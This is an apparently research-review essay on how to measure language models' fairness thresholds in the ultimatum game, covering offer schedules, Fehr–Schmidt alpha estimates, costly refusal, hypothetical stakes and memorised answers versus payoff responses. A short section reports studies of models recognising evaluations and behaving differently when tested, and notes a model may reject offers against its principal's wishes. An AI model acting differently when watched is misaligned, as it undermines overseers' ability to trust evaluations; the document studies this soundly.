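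Testing a single offer, such as $20, is an efficient way to compare two conditions, such as a human and an AI proposer, because every response is to the same offer. It cannot locate a threshold. A model that always accepts $20 may have a threshold anywhere from zero to $20. One that always rejects $20 may accept $21 or may refuse every offer, including an equal split. The design can also miss a real difference between conditions. If the threshold is $30 in one condition and $45 in the other, a model whose answers vary little will reject $20 in both.

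### Stated minimums and actual offers in people

Economists call these formats the direct-response method and the strategy method, and have compared them for decades. In the direct-response method, a participant learns what the first player did and then reacts. In the strategy method, the participant decides in advance how to react to every possible move. Economists use the strategy method to collect responses to moves that first players rarely make. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) gives an example from another game, in which only 5 of 66 first players made the move that let the second player choose. Direct response would have produced 5 observations of the second player's choice, while the strategy method produced 66.

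In *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, Chen and Schonger (2025) report the closest human counterpart to the choice that AI researchers face. Their laboratory experiment in Magdeburg had 418 participants and a pie of €1. Some responders reacted to an actual offer, some filled in a full schedule of responses, and some stated a minimum. With the size of the offer held constant, responders were about 16 percentage points less likely to accept under the schedule than when they faced an actual offer. Stating a minimum lowered acceptance by another 4 points.

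The size of the gap is uncertain because actual offers cluster near an equal split, while a schedule also covers the very low offers that people mostly refuse. A straight-line adjustment for the offer corrects for this only roughly. An earlier online experiment by Chen and Schonger gives a cleaner comparison because the proposers did not know which format the responder would face and the analysis used one decision per pair. It found a gap of 22 points, but had only 78 responders.

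Even the direction of the effect varies between experiments. Brandts and Charness describe one by Robert Oxoby and Kendra McLeish in which people were more lenient under the strategy method. When the offer was 2 out of 10, 39 per cent accepted it if they had to decide on each possible offer in advance, and nobody accepted it when responding to the actual offer. Of the 29 comparisons that Brandts and Charness surveyed, across many games, 16 found no difference between the methods, 4 found one and 9 were mixed. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* reports an online experiment with over 8,000 participants that included an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, in which the strategy method did not appear to change responders' preferences.

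An experiment by Olivier Armantier, also in the survey, tested whether responders stick to the minimum offer they say they will accept. Responders stated a minimum, saw the offer and could then change their minds, with a 50 per cent chance that the computer would honour the change. They changed their minds only 5.9 per cent of the time, most often when the offer was just below their minimum. This low rate is weak evidence of consistency because it includes offers above the minimum, which responders had no reason to reconsider. A rate based only on offers below the minimum would be informative.

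The human evidence gives no correction factor for language models, and borrowing one would be risky. But researchers who work with models can avoid the trade-off that led to the strategy method. They can present each offer as the actual one in a fresh conversation and still collect a complete schedule of responses.

### From counts to a threshold

Suppose a researcher makes five offers out of $100, each in 100 fresh conversations, and gets the following invented results.

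| Offer | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4 | 96 | 4% |
| $20 | 22 | 78 | 22% |
| $30 | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| $40 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| $50 | 99 | 1 | 99% |

The last column is the acceptance function at five points. The single refusal of an equal split suggests that mistakes are rare. Acceptance passes 50 per cent somewhere between $20 and $30, and a straight line between those two points puts the crossing at

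20 + 10 × (50 − 22) / (64 − 22) = 26.7,

or $26.70. A researcher can also fit an S-shaped curve to all five points, usually the logistic curve

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*s* − *s*\*))),

where *s* is the offered share, *s*\* is the threshold and *k* measures how sharply the model switches. Here the curve gives the same threshold to within about ten cents. It also supplies *k*, which separates a model with a firm cut-off from one that wavers over a wide range of offers.

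Sampling error in the rates on either side of the threshold makes the threshold uncertain too. With 100 answers at each offer, the standard error is about 4 percentage points at $20 and 5 at $30. In the straight-line formula, these errors give the threshold a standard error of about 83 cents and a 95 per cent interval from roughly $25.00 to $28.30.

### From a threshold to alpha

In the Fehr–Schmidt function, a responder is indifferent at the share *s* = α / (1 + 2α). Multiplying out gives *s* + 2α*s* = α, so *s* = α(1 − 2*s*), and therefore

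α = *s* / (1 − 2*s*).

A threshold of 26.7 per cent corresponds to an α of 0.57, and the interval from 25.0 to 28.3 per cent corresponds to α between 0.50 and 0.65.

That interval assumes the straight line. Without that assumption, the data show only that acceptance passes one half somewhere between $20 and $30, so α could be anything from 0.33 to 0.75. More repetitions at the same five offers would narrow the interval but not the range from 0.33 to 0.75. Narrowing that range requires additional offers between $20 and $30. For example, if offers in one-dollar steps placed the crossing between $26 and $27, α would lie between 0.54 and 0.59.

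The same gap between offers does far more damage near an equal split, as the formula shows for gaps of five percentage points.

| Threshold lies between | α lies between |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 0.06 and 0.13 |
| 20% and 25% | 0.33 and 0.50 |
| 30% and 35% | 0.75 and 1.17 |
| 40% and 45% | 2.00 and 4.50 |
| 45% and 50% | 4.50 and infinity |

As the offer approaches half, the gap between the two players' shares, 1 − 2*s*, shrinks to zero, and only a responder with an enormous dislike of being behind would give up nearly half the pie to avoid it. A small error in *s* changes α by 1 / (1 − 2*s*)² times as much, which is 4 times at a threshold of 25 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent. Above one half, where the Fehr–Schmidt function no longer applies, the formula gives a meaningless negative α. Averaging α over several models or prompts is therefore risky, since a single threshold of 49 per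 cent gives an α of 24.5, which dominates the mean. Averaging the thresholds or reporting the median α is safer.

Corazzini and colleagues' estimate shows how a coarse grid can mislead at the low end too. They report an α of 0.454 for Gemma, below the 0.6 to 1.0 they give as typical of people, and interpret it as a weak inclination to punish unfair splits. But if the model accepts any positive offer, it accepts 1 unit out of 10, and its α can be at most 1/8, or 0.125. With an α of 0.454, accepting that offer would be worth 1 − 0.454 × 8 = −2.6, so the model should have refused it.

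The small pies are a likely source of the trouble. One unit is the lowest positive offer on every pie, but it is a tenth of a pie of 10, a third of a pie of 3 and half of a pie of 2. A responder with no concern for fairness would have a measured threshold of 1 unit on all of them. Taken at face value, that threshold gives an α of 0.125 on the pie of 10, 1 on the pie of 3 and infinity on the pie of 2. Such values are better read as upper limits on α, which could still be zero. Whole-unit offers also make it hard to interpret the thresholds of 1.52 units for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. The difference of 0.06 can only come from averaging or interpolation, and Corazzini and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

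### Unusable and inconsistent answers

Models sometimes reply that an AI cannot make such decisions, or discuss fairness at length without choosing. Wang and colleagues discarded invalid answers and kept sampling until they had 100 valid ones, which is common practice. Of the 12 published experiments they reviewed, only four reported how many answers were invalid. Discarding is harmless if invalid answers are equally likely at every offer and unrelated to what the model would have chosen, but it can bias the results if a model tends to discuss fairness instead of choosing when the offer is very low. If a model gives 36 acceptances, 24 rejections and 40 unusable replies at $10, the acceptance rate among valid answers is 60 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 76 per cent, and the threshold may lie on either side of $10. Researchers should report the invalid share for each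 offer separately. They should also read a sample of the replies, because a program that searches for the word "accept" will count "I cannot accept this" as an acceptance.

Repetition can give a false sense of precision. GPT-4o's 100 identical answers have a standard deviation of zero, but they are one model's response to one prompt, and asking another 900 times would reveal little more. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of answers over all five decisions as a fraction of the possible range, and found 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.030 for DeepSeek and 0.231 for people. The human figure reflects differences between individuals, which repeated sampling from one model does not reproduce. Researchers learn more by varying the wording, the pie size and the order of the two options than by adding repetitions, and they should calculate the margin of error from the variation between wordings. Wang and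 colleagues also advise fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process, so that others can replicate the results. In a repeated test, each run needs its own recorded seed, because runs with the same seed may produce identical answers.

Acceptance may also fail to rise steadily with the offer. A model might accept $20, reject $25 and accept $30. Chen and Schonger note in the working version of *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that people who fill in a full schedule may also switch more than once, which asking only for their minimum would conceal. Taking the first offer accepted over half the time as the threshold can then give a badly wrong estimate, because that offer may have passed the halfway mark by chance. A model that accepts a given offer 45 per cent of the time will still accept it more than 50 times in 100 in about one test out of seven,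 and a schedule with small steps may include several such offers. Fitting a curve to all the offers reduces this bias. If the reversals persist across new repetitions and wordings, however, the model has no single threshold, and the researcher should report the acceptance function without one.

The last check compares a model's stated minimum with its own decisions. The Wang, Huang and Jackson teams collected only the stated number from responders, so their results cannot show whether GPT-4o, for example, would really take $1. When Huang's team asked models about human behaviour, they did find a related gap between what a model can describe and what it produces when asked to choose. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they wrote it out in full than when the researchers sampled their answers one by one.

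A researcher can easily check whether a model's decisions match its stated minimum by asking for the minimum in one set of fresh conversations, running the schedule in another, and counting how often the decisions contradict the median stated figure. If a model's stated minimum is $30 but it accepts $10 in 95 of 100 conversations, the statement shows that it can produce a fairness norm on request, but making that statement did not involve refusing any money. If its stated minimum is $1 but it turns down $20, it has made a costly rejection that the direct question would not have revealed.

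## Making refusal costly and removing any future payoff

A person who rejects $3 in a laboratory loses $3, but it is often unclear whether anyone loses anything when a language model does the same. In many tests the prompt names a sum, the model answers "reject", and no money changes hands. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) states the game in points, with the model starting on 0 and its partner on 100. Such points matter to a responder only if something else depends on them.

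An experimenter can give the model something to lose by refusing. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room held messages on topics the model had named as interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. In one condition the model had 200 coins, and entering the room with its favoured topics cost 20 coins, against 2 for the room of criticism, leaving fewer coins for later rooms. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose, even tedious ones. An ultimatum game could draw on these designs by paying accepted offers in coins that the model can later spend on tasks it is known to prefer. A model that refused an offer would then give up some of those tasks and gain nothing.

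The money can also belong to a person the model acts for, called its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and no human approved the deals. The agents traded in four parallel markets, but the company honoured the deals from only one, where they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. An ultimatum experiment could similarly pay out one conversation drawn at random. Any refusal might then cost the principal real money, at little expense to the experimenter.

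### Can a model lose anything?

A sceptic will say that a model's refusal isn't costly, because the model has no use for money and keeps nothing when the conversation ends. On this view, the model is role-playing what an offended person would say.

Some evidence suggests that models don't treat numbers in a prompt as stakes. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with all penalties multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The rescaling doesn't change the incentives, yet cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions in different models. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. People also react to the size of the stakes, though usually modestly, so sensitivity to scale alone doesn't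 prove role-play. It is harder to explain the reversed effect of the personas as an attempt to keep penalties low.

When Wang and colleagues removed the payment scheme from the prompt in budgeting tasks, GPT-4o's consistency score fell by only 0.004. The promise of payment hardly mattered, which fits the sceptic's view, but it fits equally well with a model that pursues the stated numbers with or without a promise of payment.

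One can answer the sceptic by defining cost in terms of behaviour. If an agent reliably takes the larger payoff when nothing else is at issue, a smaller payoff is a cost because it sets back an objective the agent demonstrably pursues, whatever the agent does or doesn't feel. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers some support from portfolio choices, where models responded to the economic content of a menu and not to its irrelevant features. But a model may pursue money in a portfolio task and ignore it in a bargaining game, so the experimenter has to show that the model pursues money in the game itself.

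A simple control is to offer the model a choice between $20 and nothing, in the same format but with no other player. If it takes the $20 in 99 of 100 conversations, but rejects $20 out of $100 in 78 of 100 games, it is giving up money that it otherwise almost always takes. If it takes the $20 only half the time in the control, its refusals in the game are very weak evidence of such a sacrifice. A further test is to vary the payoff for rejecting, since a responder that weighs costs should reject more often when rejection pays more.

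Role-play becomes the better explanation if refusals depend on details that don't change anyone's payoff, such as stating the same sum in cents, or if they vanish when the prompt no longer assigns the model a role. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of the second kind, applied to models' preference for themselves. The researchers removed the system prompt, the standing instruction that had told the model who it was, to see whether the preference remained.

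A model that passes every test could still be imitating, very consistently, a person who likes money and hates unfairness, and choice experiments can't rule that out. This matters a good deal for whether the model itself has anything to lose, but much less for predicting its behaviour. If the model's refusal loses its principal $20, the principal loses that money whether or not the model is imitating someone.

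### What people do when the money is not real

People may reject more offers when a payoff is only described than when it is real. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1999) had pairs of Indonesian students divide 200,000 rupiah, about three times what the average participant spent in a month. The money was real in one session and hypothetical in another. Responders accepted 89.7 per cent of the real offers and 55.3 per cent of the hypothetical ones. Acceptance was still about 34 percentage points lower for hypothetical money in a regression that held the offered share constant, so differences in the offers don't explain the gap. However, each condition was a single session, so the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

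Gillis and Hettler (2007), in *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game*, found a gap in the same direction with a $10 pie. Over ten rounds, responders accepted 78 per cent of offers in the paid session and between 50 and 69 per cent in three unpaid ones. Offers were lower in two of the unpaid sessions, which could explain some of the extra refusals. In the third, offers were slightly higher than in the paid session, yet responders accepted only half of them. Each session had only 8 to 12 pairs, and the gap did not appear in the first round.

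A larger online experiment found less effect from stakes. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, recruited 756 people for four games, with either up to $1 at stake or nothing. In the ultimatum game, the minimum acceptable offers of paid and unpaid responders did not differ significantly. But that comparison excluded inconsistent responders, who accepted some low offer while rejecting a higher one, and more of the unpaid responders were inconsistent. When these people were included, paid responders rejected some offers, including the 30 per cent offer, less often than unpaid responders did.

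Unpaid responders seem to refuse more often or less consistently, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Unpaid choices may also lean towards fair-looking splits. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), an online experiment with 1,195 people, hypothetical choices clustered around the equal split more than paid ones did. Those participants were deciding how much money to give away, so the result is only indirect evidence about responders.

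Researchers cannot replace a large real payment with a hypothetical one. Cameron's responders did not change their rejection rate significantly when the hypothetical pie grew from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013), however, reports that students' minimum acceptable offers in a questionnaire did vary with amounts from about $1 to $10,000. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) concludes that the wider literature on stake size is also mixed.

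The fairest human comparison for a model playing for hypothetical money is with people who also played for hypothetical money. If the model refuses more often than paid participants do, the lack of payment may be the reason. Paying real money does not fully solve this problem, because the model is given only a written promise of cash that a person could see. Real payment makes that promise true and means that someone loses money when the model refuses, but it cannot change the model's answer unless the model treats the promise as true.

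### Ending the game with the answer

A costly refusal may still be self-interested if the responder expects to gain from it later. The experimenter has to design the game so that no later gain is possible, and tell the model this. Each offer should be made in a fresh conversation, through an interface with no memory of earlier sessions, since some chat products carry notes from one conversation to the next. The counterpart should have no name, no history and no way of recognising the responder.

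*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of a different two-player game, uses suitable wording: "This is a one-time decision. You will not interact with this participant again." This rules out a rematch, but a responder might still refuse in order to influence other people who hear about it. An ultimatum prompt could close that gap as follows:

> This is a single decision between you and one other participant. Neither of you will learn who the other is. You will not deal with each other again, and no later participant will learn what you chose. The other participant has $100 to divide and offers you $20. If you accept, you receive $20 and they receive $80. If you reject, you both receive nothing.

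The statements in the prompt should be true. If a script generates the offer but the prompt attributes it to another participant, a capable model may infer that no such participant exists. The experimenter can recruit people to make the offers and restrict their options so that low offers are common, as Buskens and colleagues did with human players. Or the prompt can state that a computer chose the split, though a refusal then can't be a response to anyone's unkindness.

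Comprehension questions can check whether the model has understood the game. Cameron asked responders how much they would receive if they accepted, and dropped those who answered wrongly from the analysis of responders. Amir and colleagues admitted only people who had correctly answered every question about the rules and their pay. An experimenter could ask a model what each player gets after a rejection and whether its choice can affect any later game. Asking after the decision is safer, because a question about payoffs asked beforehand becomes part of the prompt and may push the model towards calculating. Discarding conversations with wrong answers could bias the rejection rate, so the experimenter should report the rate with and without them.

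### Searching the transcripts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the experimenter should search it for mentions of reputation, future offers, deterrence or teaching the proposer a lesson. These suggest that the model has ignored or disbelieved the statement that nothing follows the game. A model might also reason that many copies of it face the same choice, so a general policy of refusing would improve the offers they all get. Promising that there will be no rematch doesn't rule out this strategic motive.

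What a model writes may not reveal why it refused an offer. "They need to learn a lesson" may express a wish to punish, with no thought of later gain. The model may also be repeating a standard explanation of why people refuse, while something else determines its choice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work on a related question by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being in a test. This shows how loosely a model's words and choices can be connected. A model also need not write down everything that influences it, so a reason it doesn't mention may still have affected its choice.

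An experiment can test whether a model's talk of future offers reflects its reason for rejecting. Suppose the model rejects the offer in 60 of 100 games and mentions future offers in 30 of the transcripts. The experimenter then runs another 100 games, stating more firmly that the game ends after the answer, and the mentions fall to 2. If rejections fall to 35, expected future gains probably drove many of the original refusals. If rejections stay near 60, the talk was probably incidental.

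### The evaluator as a hidden audience

Even when the counterpart is anonymous, someone will read the answer, and a model that suspects a test may choose what looks good to that reader. This suspicion is plausible because in all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that suspects a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it recognizes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

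A model that recognizes the ultimatum game as a test might refuse $20 to appear principled or accept it to appear rational, so this awareness could bias the rejection rate in either direction. Telling the model that nobody is watching would be false. A better check is to put the same offer inside an ordinary task, such as settling a shared refund for a customer, and compare the rejection rate with that in the bare game. A large difference would show that the result depends on the setting, but it might be due to either the customer's presence or the missing signs of a test.

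### Refusing with someone else's money

Giving the model a principal makes the cost of refusal real, but it also changes the decision, because the model is now giving up another person's money for fairness. Its preferences may not suit the job, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* warns about delegated tasks in general. If the principal has asked for as much money as possible, refusing an offer in a one-shot game is a failure to follow instructions. Without such a request, whether refusal is acceptable depends partly on what people think a delegate may do.

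Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it is to reject each whole-dollar offer, from $0 to $10, when the proposer has $10 to split. Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen item matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. One group judged a person rejecting another person's offer. In the other two groups, a language model acted for the responder in one and for the proposer in the other. The table gives average ratings at selected offers, calculated from the published regression estimates, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

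| Offer | Person rejects a person's offer | Model rejects a person's offer | Person rejects a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| $3 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| $8 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.41 |

Participants judged a model's refusal much as they judged a person's, with no significant difference overall or at any single offer once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people do not object to machines enforcing fairness. Their estimates are slightly less favorable to the machine at the lowest offers, so people may judge its refusals there a little more harshly.

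Overall, participants found rejection more appropriate when the model made the offer. The abstract presents this as a general result, but the difference was significant only for offers of $6 or more, where the model was giving away most of its principal's money. Participants did not find it more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person. These ratings of a norm may not match behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a person.

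The ratings also don't show how principals would judge a refusal, because the participants who rated whether it was proper had not lost any money to it. Someone may approve of a delegate that turns down $2 out of $10 and still be annoyed if the $2 was theirs. An experimenter who pays real principals can ask them beforehand which offers they would want refused, then count how often the model's refusals go against their wishes.

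## Telling a response to payoffs from a remembered answer

A model may turn down $20 out of $100 without taking the $20 into account, simply because its training text describes people refusing low offers. The ultimatum game is common in textbooks, research papers and lecture notes, and models train on text of this kind. Making the refusal costly and final doesn't rule this out, because the model can reproduce the same result whatever the stakes.

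The textbook solution to the ultimatum game is to accept any positive amount, but people often refuse low offers. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, puts the point below which they often refuse at roughly 30 per cent of the pot. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite an average human threshold of 33.35 per cent from work by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. A model may therefore be repeating the textbook if it accepts everything, or the experimental results if it refuses anything below a third.

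Teo argues that people depart from a game's theoretical solution because they can't do all the computation it requires, while a model retrieves the worked-out answer without doing the computation. Teo therefore expects models to play famous games as theory prescribes, unless the prompt invites humanlike behaviour, and to show irregularities of their own only in unfamiliar games. GPT-4o's 100 identical answers of $1 fit this prediction. But Teo's paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments, and the retrieval argument doesn't explain why a model should recall the solution rather than the equally famous human refusals.

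### Changing what rejection pays

An experimenter can distinguish a responder that reacts to payoffs from one that repeats a remembered answer by changing the outside option, which is what the responder receives if it rejects. Suppose rejection gives the responder 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder that maximizes its points should now reject an offer of 33. One that repeats the human result will accept 33 and give up 7 points, and one that repeats the textbook solution will accept even 10. To detect a responder that repeats the human result, the experimenter needs offers between 30 and 40, because that responder and a points-maximizing one would both reject offers below 30 and accept offers above 40.

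Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran this test as part of SILICA, a set of games for checking whether groups of language models behave like people. The twelve models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the original design, each model played both roles, and seven of the nine models examined never faced an offer between 30 and 40. Bin Tareaf therefore added fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer, and ran them first with rejection worth nothing and again with rejection worth 40.

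Five models had these thresholds:

| Model | Rejection pays 0 | Rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |

Each model's threshold seems to be the highest offer it still mostly rejected. Qwen3-32B, with a threshold of 30, rejected offers from 10 to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37.

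Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reproduce the reasoning of a larger one, had its threshold where the new payoff requires. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf classifies Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as having moved part of the way, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral as having moved in the wrong direction.

Three models had no threshold under the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40, while Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 refused too rarely and erratically to show a threshold. The other three, Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2, did not change their behaviour when the payoff changed. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2 rejected nearly everything in the standard game, where accepting always earns more than rejecting.

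An average across the offers would have hidden most of this, because under the new payoffs a model that refuses every offer, regardless of the amount, makes the profitable choice at six of the nine offers, or 67 per cent of the time. The median model in SILICA made the profitable choice 61 per cent of the time, and R1-Distill did so 98 per cent of the time.

Bin Tareaf takes a threshold as evidence of a real preference only if it shifts with the incentive, and just one of the twelve models passes that test. On this reading, Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a memorised boundary, since its threshold appeared at the human figure when the payoffs implied 37. The model behaved similarly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs made cooperation the best choice in every round. It never defected in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Last-round defection is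 a well-known human pattern, but the payoffs in this game gave no reason for it.

These results come from small models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest ones. R1-Distill was the only reasoning-trained model and completed only part of the SILICA battery. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode throughout. Switching it on for Qwen3-32B would easily test whether written reasoning moves a threshold from 30 towards 40 within a single model. One person designed, ran and analysed the whole study. Bin Tareaf deposited an analysis plan before the first run, but its cut-offs for telling memory from computation covered only three other games.

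### What a fair-minded responder would do

Bin Tareaf's tally labels responses by comparing them with what a self-interested responder would do. A responder who dislikes inequality should also react to the new payoffs, though it need not end up at 40. The Fehr–Schmidt function can be used to predict where it should end up.

Suppose the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, as in the standard game, and the offer is *s* points out of 100, with *s* below 50. As before, accepting is worth *s* − α(100 − 2*s*) to the responder. Rejecting now gives it 40 points and puts it 40 ahead, for a utility of 40 − 40β. The responder accepts when

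*s* − α(100 − 2*s*) ≥ 40(1 − β),

which gives a threshold of

*s*\* = (40(1 − β) + 100α) / (1 + 2α).

The table compares this with the standard-game threshold, 100α / (1 + 2α), and with the two kinds of recall.

| Responder | Rejection pays 0 | Rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (α = 0, β = 0) | 0 | 40 |
| Inequity-averse (α = 0.5, β = 0) | 25 | 45 |
| Inequity-averse (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | 25 | 40 |
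| Repeats the human result | about 30 | about 30 |
| Repeats the textbook solution | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 40 under the new payoffs fits both a purely self-interested responder and one with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. The second responder's dislike of getting less than the proposer (α) raises the threshold, and its discomfort at rejecting and getting 40 while the proposer gets nothing (β) lowers it by the same amount. These effects cancel whenever β is half of α, which means many fair-minded responders would also have a threshold of 40. Only the standard game distinguishes them from a self-interested responder, which accepts every offer there.

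The standard game alone can't distinguish a response to payoffs from a remembered answer either. In that game, a responder with α at 0.75 has a threshold of 30, the same as one that repeats the human result, and a self-interested responder makes the same choices as one that repeats the textbook answer. Corazzini and colleagues estimated α for Gemma-7B from standard-game thresholds alone, so their data can't show whether the model was indifferent to inequality or had learned the textbook answer.

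Inequity aversion could explain the models that moved "part of the way". A responder with α at 0.6 and β at 0.5 has thresholds of 27.3 in the standard game and 36.4 in the new one. On Bin Tareaf's schedule it would reject offers up to 25 and 33 respectively, as Qwen3-14B did. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the thresholds are 33.3 and 43.3, which reproduces Qwen2.5-7B's figures of 33 and 40. (It is odd to say Qwen2.5-7B fell short, since refusing 40 costs nothing when rejection also pays 40.) These fits are weak evidence that either model is inequity-averse, because two free parameters can fit a wide range of upward moves. But they do show that a threshold below or above 40 doesn't imply that a model ignored the payoffs.

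R1-Distill's result also fits both readings. Self-interest explains its behaviour if it accepted nearly every offer in the standard game, but if it refused offers up to 20 or 25 there, it would look more like the responder in the third row of the table.

A responder can react to payoffs without showing a change in its measured threshold. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, the new payoff raises the threshold by 40(1 − β) / (1 + 2α), which can be small. With α at 1 and β at 0.8, the threshold rises from 33.3 to 36.0, but the schedule has no offers between 33 and 37, so this responder would appear not to move. A drop is harder to explain, because no Fehr–Schmidt responder with α at or above zero and β below 1 lowers its threshold when rejection starts to pay, and neither form of recall would produce a drop either. Qwen2.5-14B's fall from 33 to 10 is probably a reaction to some other change in the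 prompt, or confusion about the rules.

Qwen3-32B's boundary at 30 also has another possible explanation. A responder with α at zero and β at 0.2 accepts every offer in the standard game, but its threshold is 32 when rejection gives it 40, so it would reject 30 and accept 33. Fehr and Schmidt rule out such a person by assuming that β is no larger than α, but that assumption may not hold for a language model. A model trained to be considerate might well accept 33 when rejecting would give it 7 more points and the proposer 67 fewer.

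An experimenter could test this by paying *both* players 40 after a rejection. Neither player is then ahead, so β drops out and the threshold becomes (40 + 100α) / (1 + 2α), which is never below 40. An inequity-averse responder should therefore refuse 33, while a model with a remembered boundary should still accept it.

Using several outside options instead of one would also help. For an outside option of *w* points, with the proposer again getting nothing, the threshold is (*w*(1 − β) + 100α) / (1 + 2α). Each extra point of *w* raises the threshold by one point for a self-interested responder and by 0.375 points for a responder with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, but doesn't change a remembered threshold. Thresholds measured at five or six values of *w* would therefore form a line whose height and slope give α and β, while a model with erratic thresholds would not fit any line.

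### What people do with an outside option

People don't follow these formulas closely either. Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, varied both players' outside options in a laboratory experiment. Responders' demands rose gradually with their own outside option, but neither self-interest nor inequity aversion predicted the results well. The players seemed to divide the money by some standard of what each was entitled to, applied inconsistently and in their own favour.

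One reason may be that an outside option changes what counts as fair. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz, 2006) extends the Fehr–Schmidt function to allow for this. A player may still regard an equal split as fair, or may think that each side should first receive its outside option and then half of what is left. If the responder can get 40 by refusing and the proposer would get nothing, the second rule gives the responder 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70 points. A responder who follows this rule and has an α of 0.5 refuses anything below 55. If the offers tested stop at 50, it would refuse them all, and an experimenter might mistake it for a model that ignores the offer.

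The schedule should therefore extend well past an equal split whenever rejection pays. A change in the threshold doesn't prove self-interest, since the new payoff may have changed the responder's idea of a fair share.

### Does it matter that a model recognises the game?

Researchers who simulate social life with language models are having a broader dispute about recall, or data leakage. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli began it with *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired models at random, had each pick a word, and rewarded pairs that matched. Whole populations settled on a single word without central direction.

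Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that models trained on text about such games would produce the same outcome. To find out whether models recognised the setup, they gave fourteen models the rules, ten times each, and asked which theory the setup resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and named the best move, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

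In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that their results aren't explained by models recognising the game. When asked whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent, so they were unlikely to be reciting findings about populations. Small groups of agents committed to a different word could also overturn an established convention, whereas models repeating a remembered answer should have kept using the established word. They add that a model may recognise a game and still respond to the prompt as written.

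They don't extend this defence to the ultimatum game. They say they chose a coordination game partly because it has no prescribed answer, unlike the ultimatum game with its famous refusals. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models to explain their choices in the ultimatum game, and most gave reliance on the existing literature as the reason. This admission is damaging because it comes from researchers who were arguing against the leakage charge, but a model's account of its own choice is poor evidence of what caused it.

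Models often recognise the experiment they are in. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies of simulated societies and found that leading models correctly identified the underlying experiment in 47.6 per cent of cases. But recognition may not affect behaviour much. Bin Tareaf asked each model, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions, and the answers predicted none of the behavioural measures. With only twelve models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

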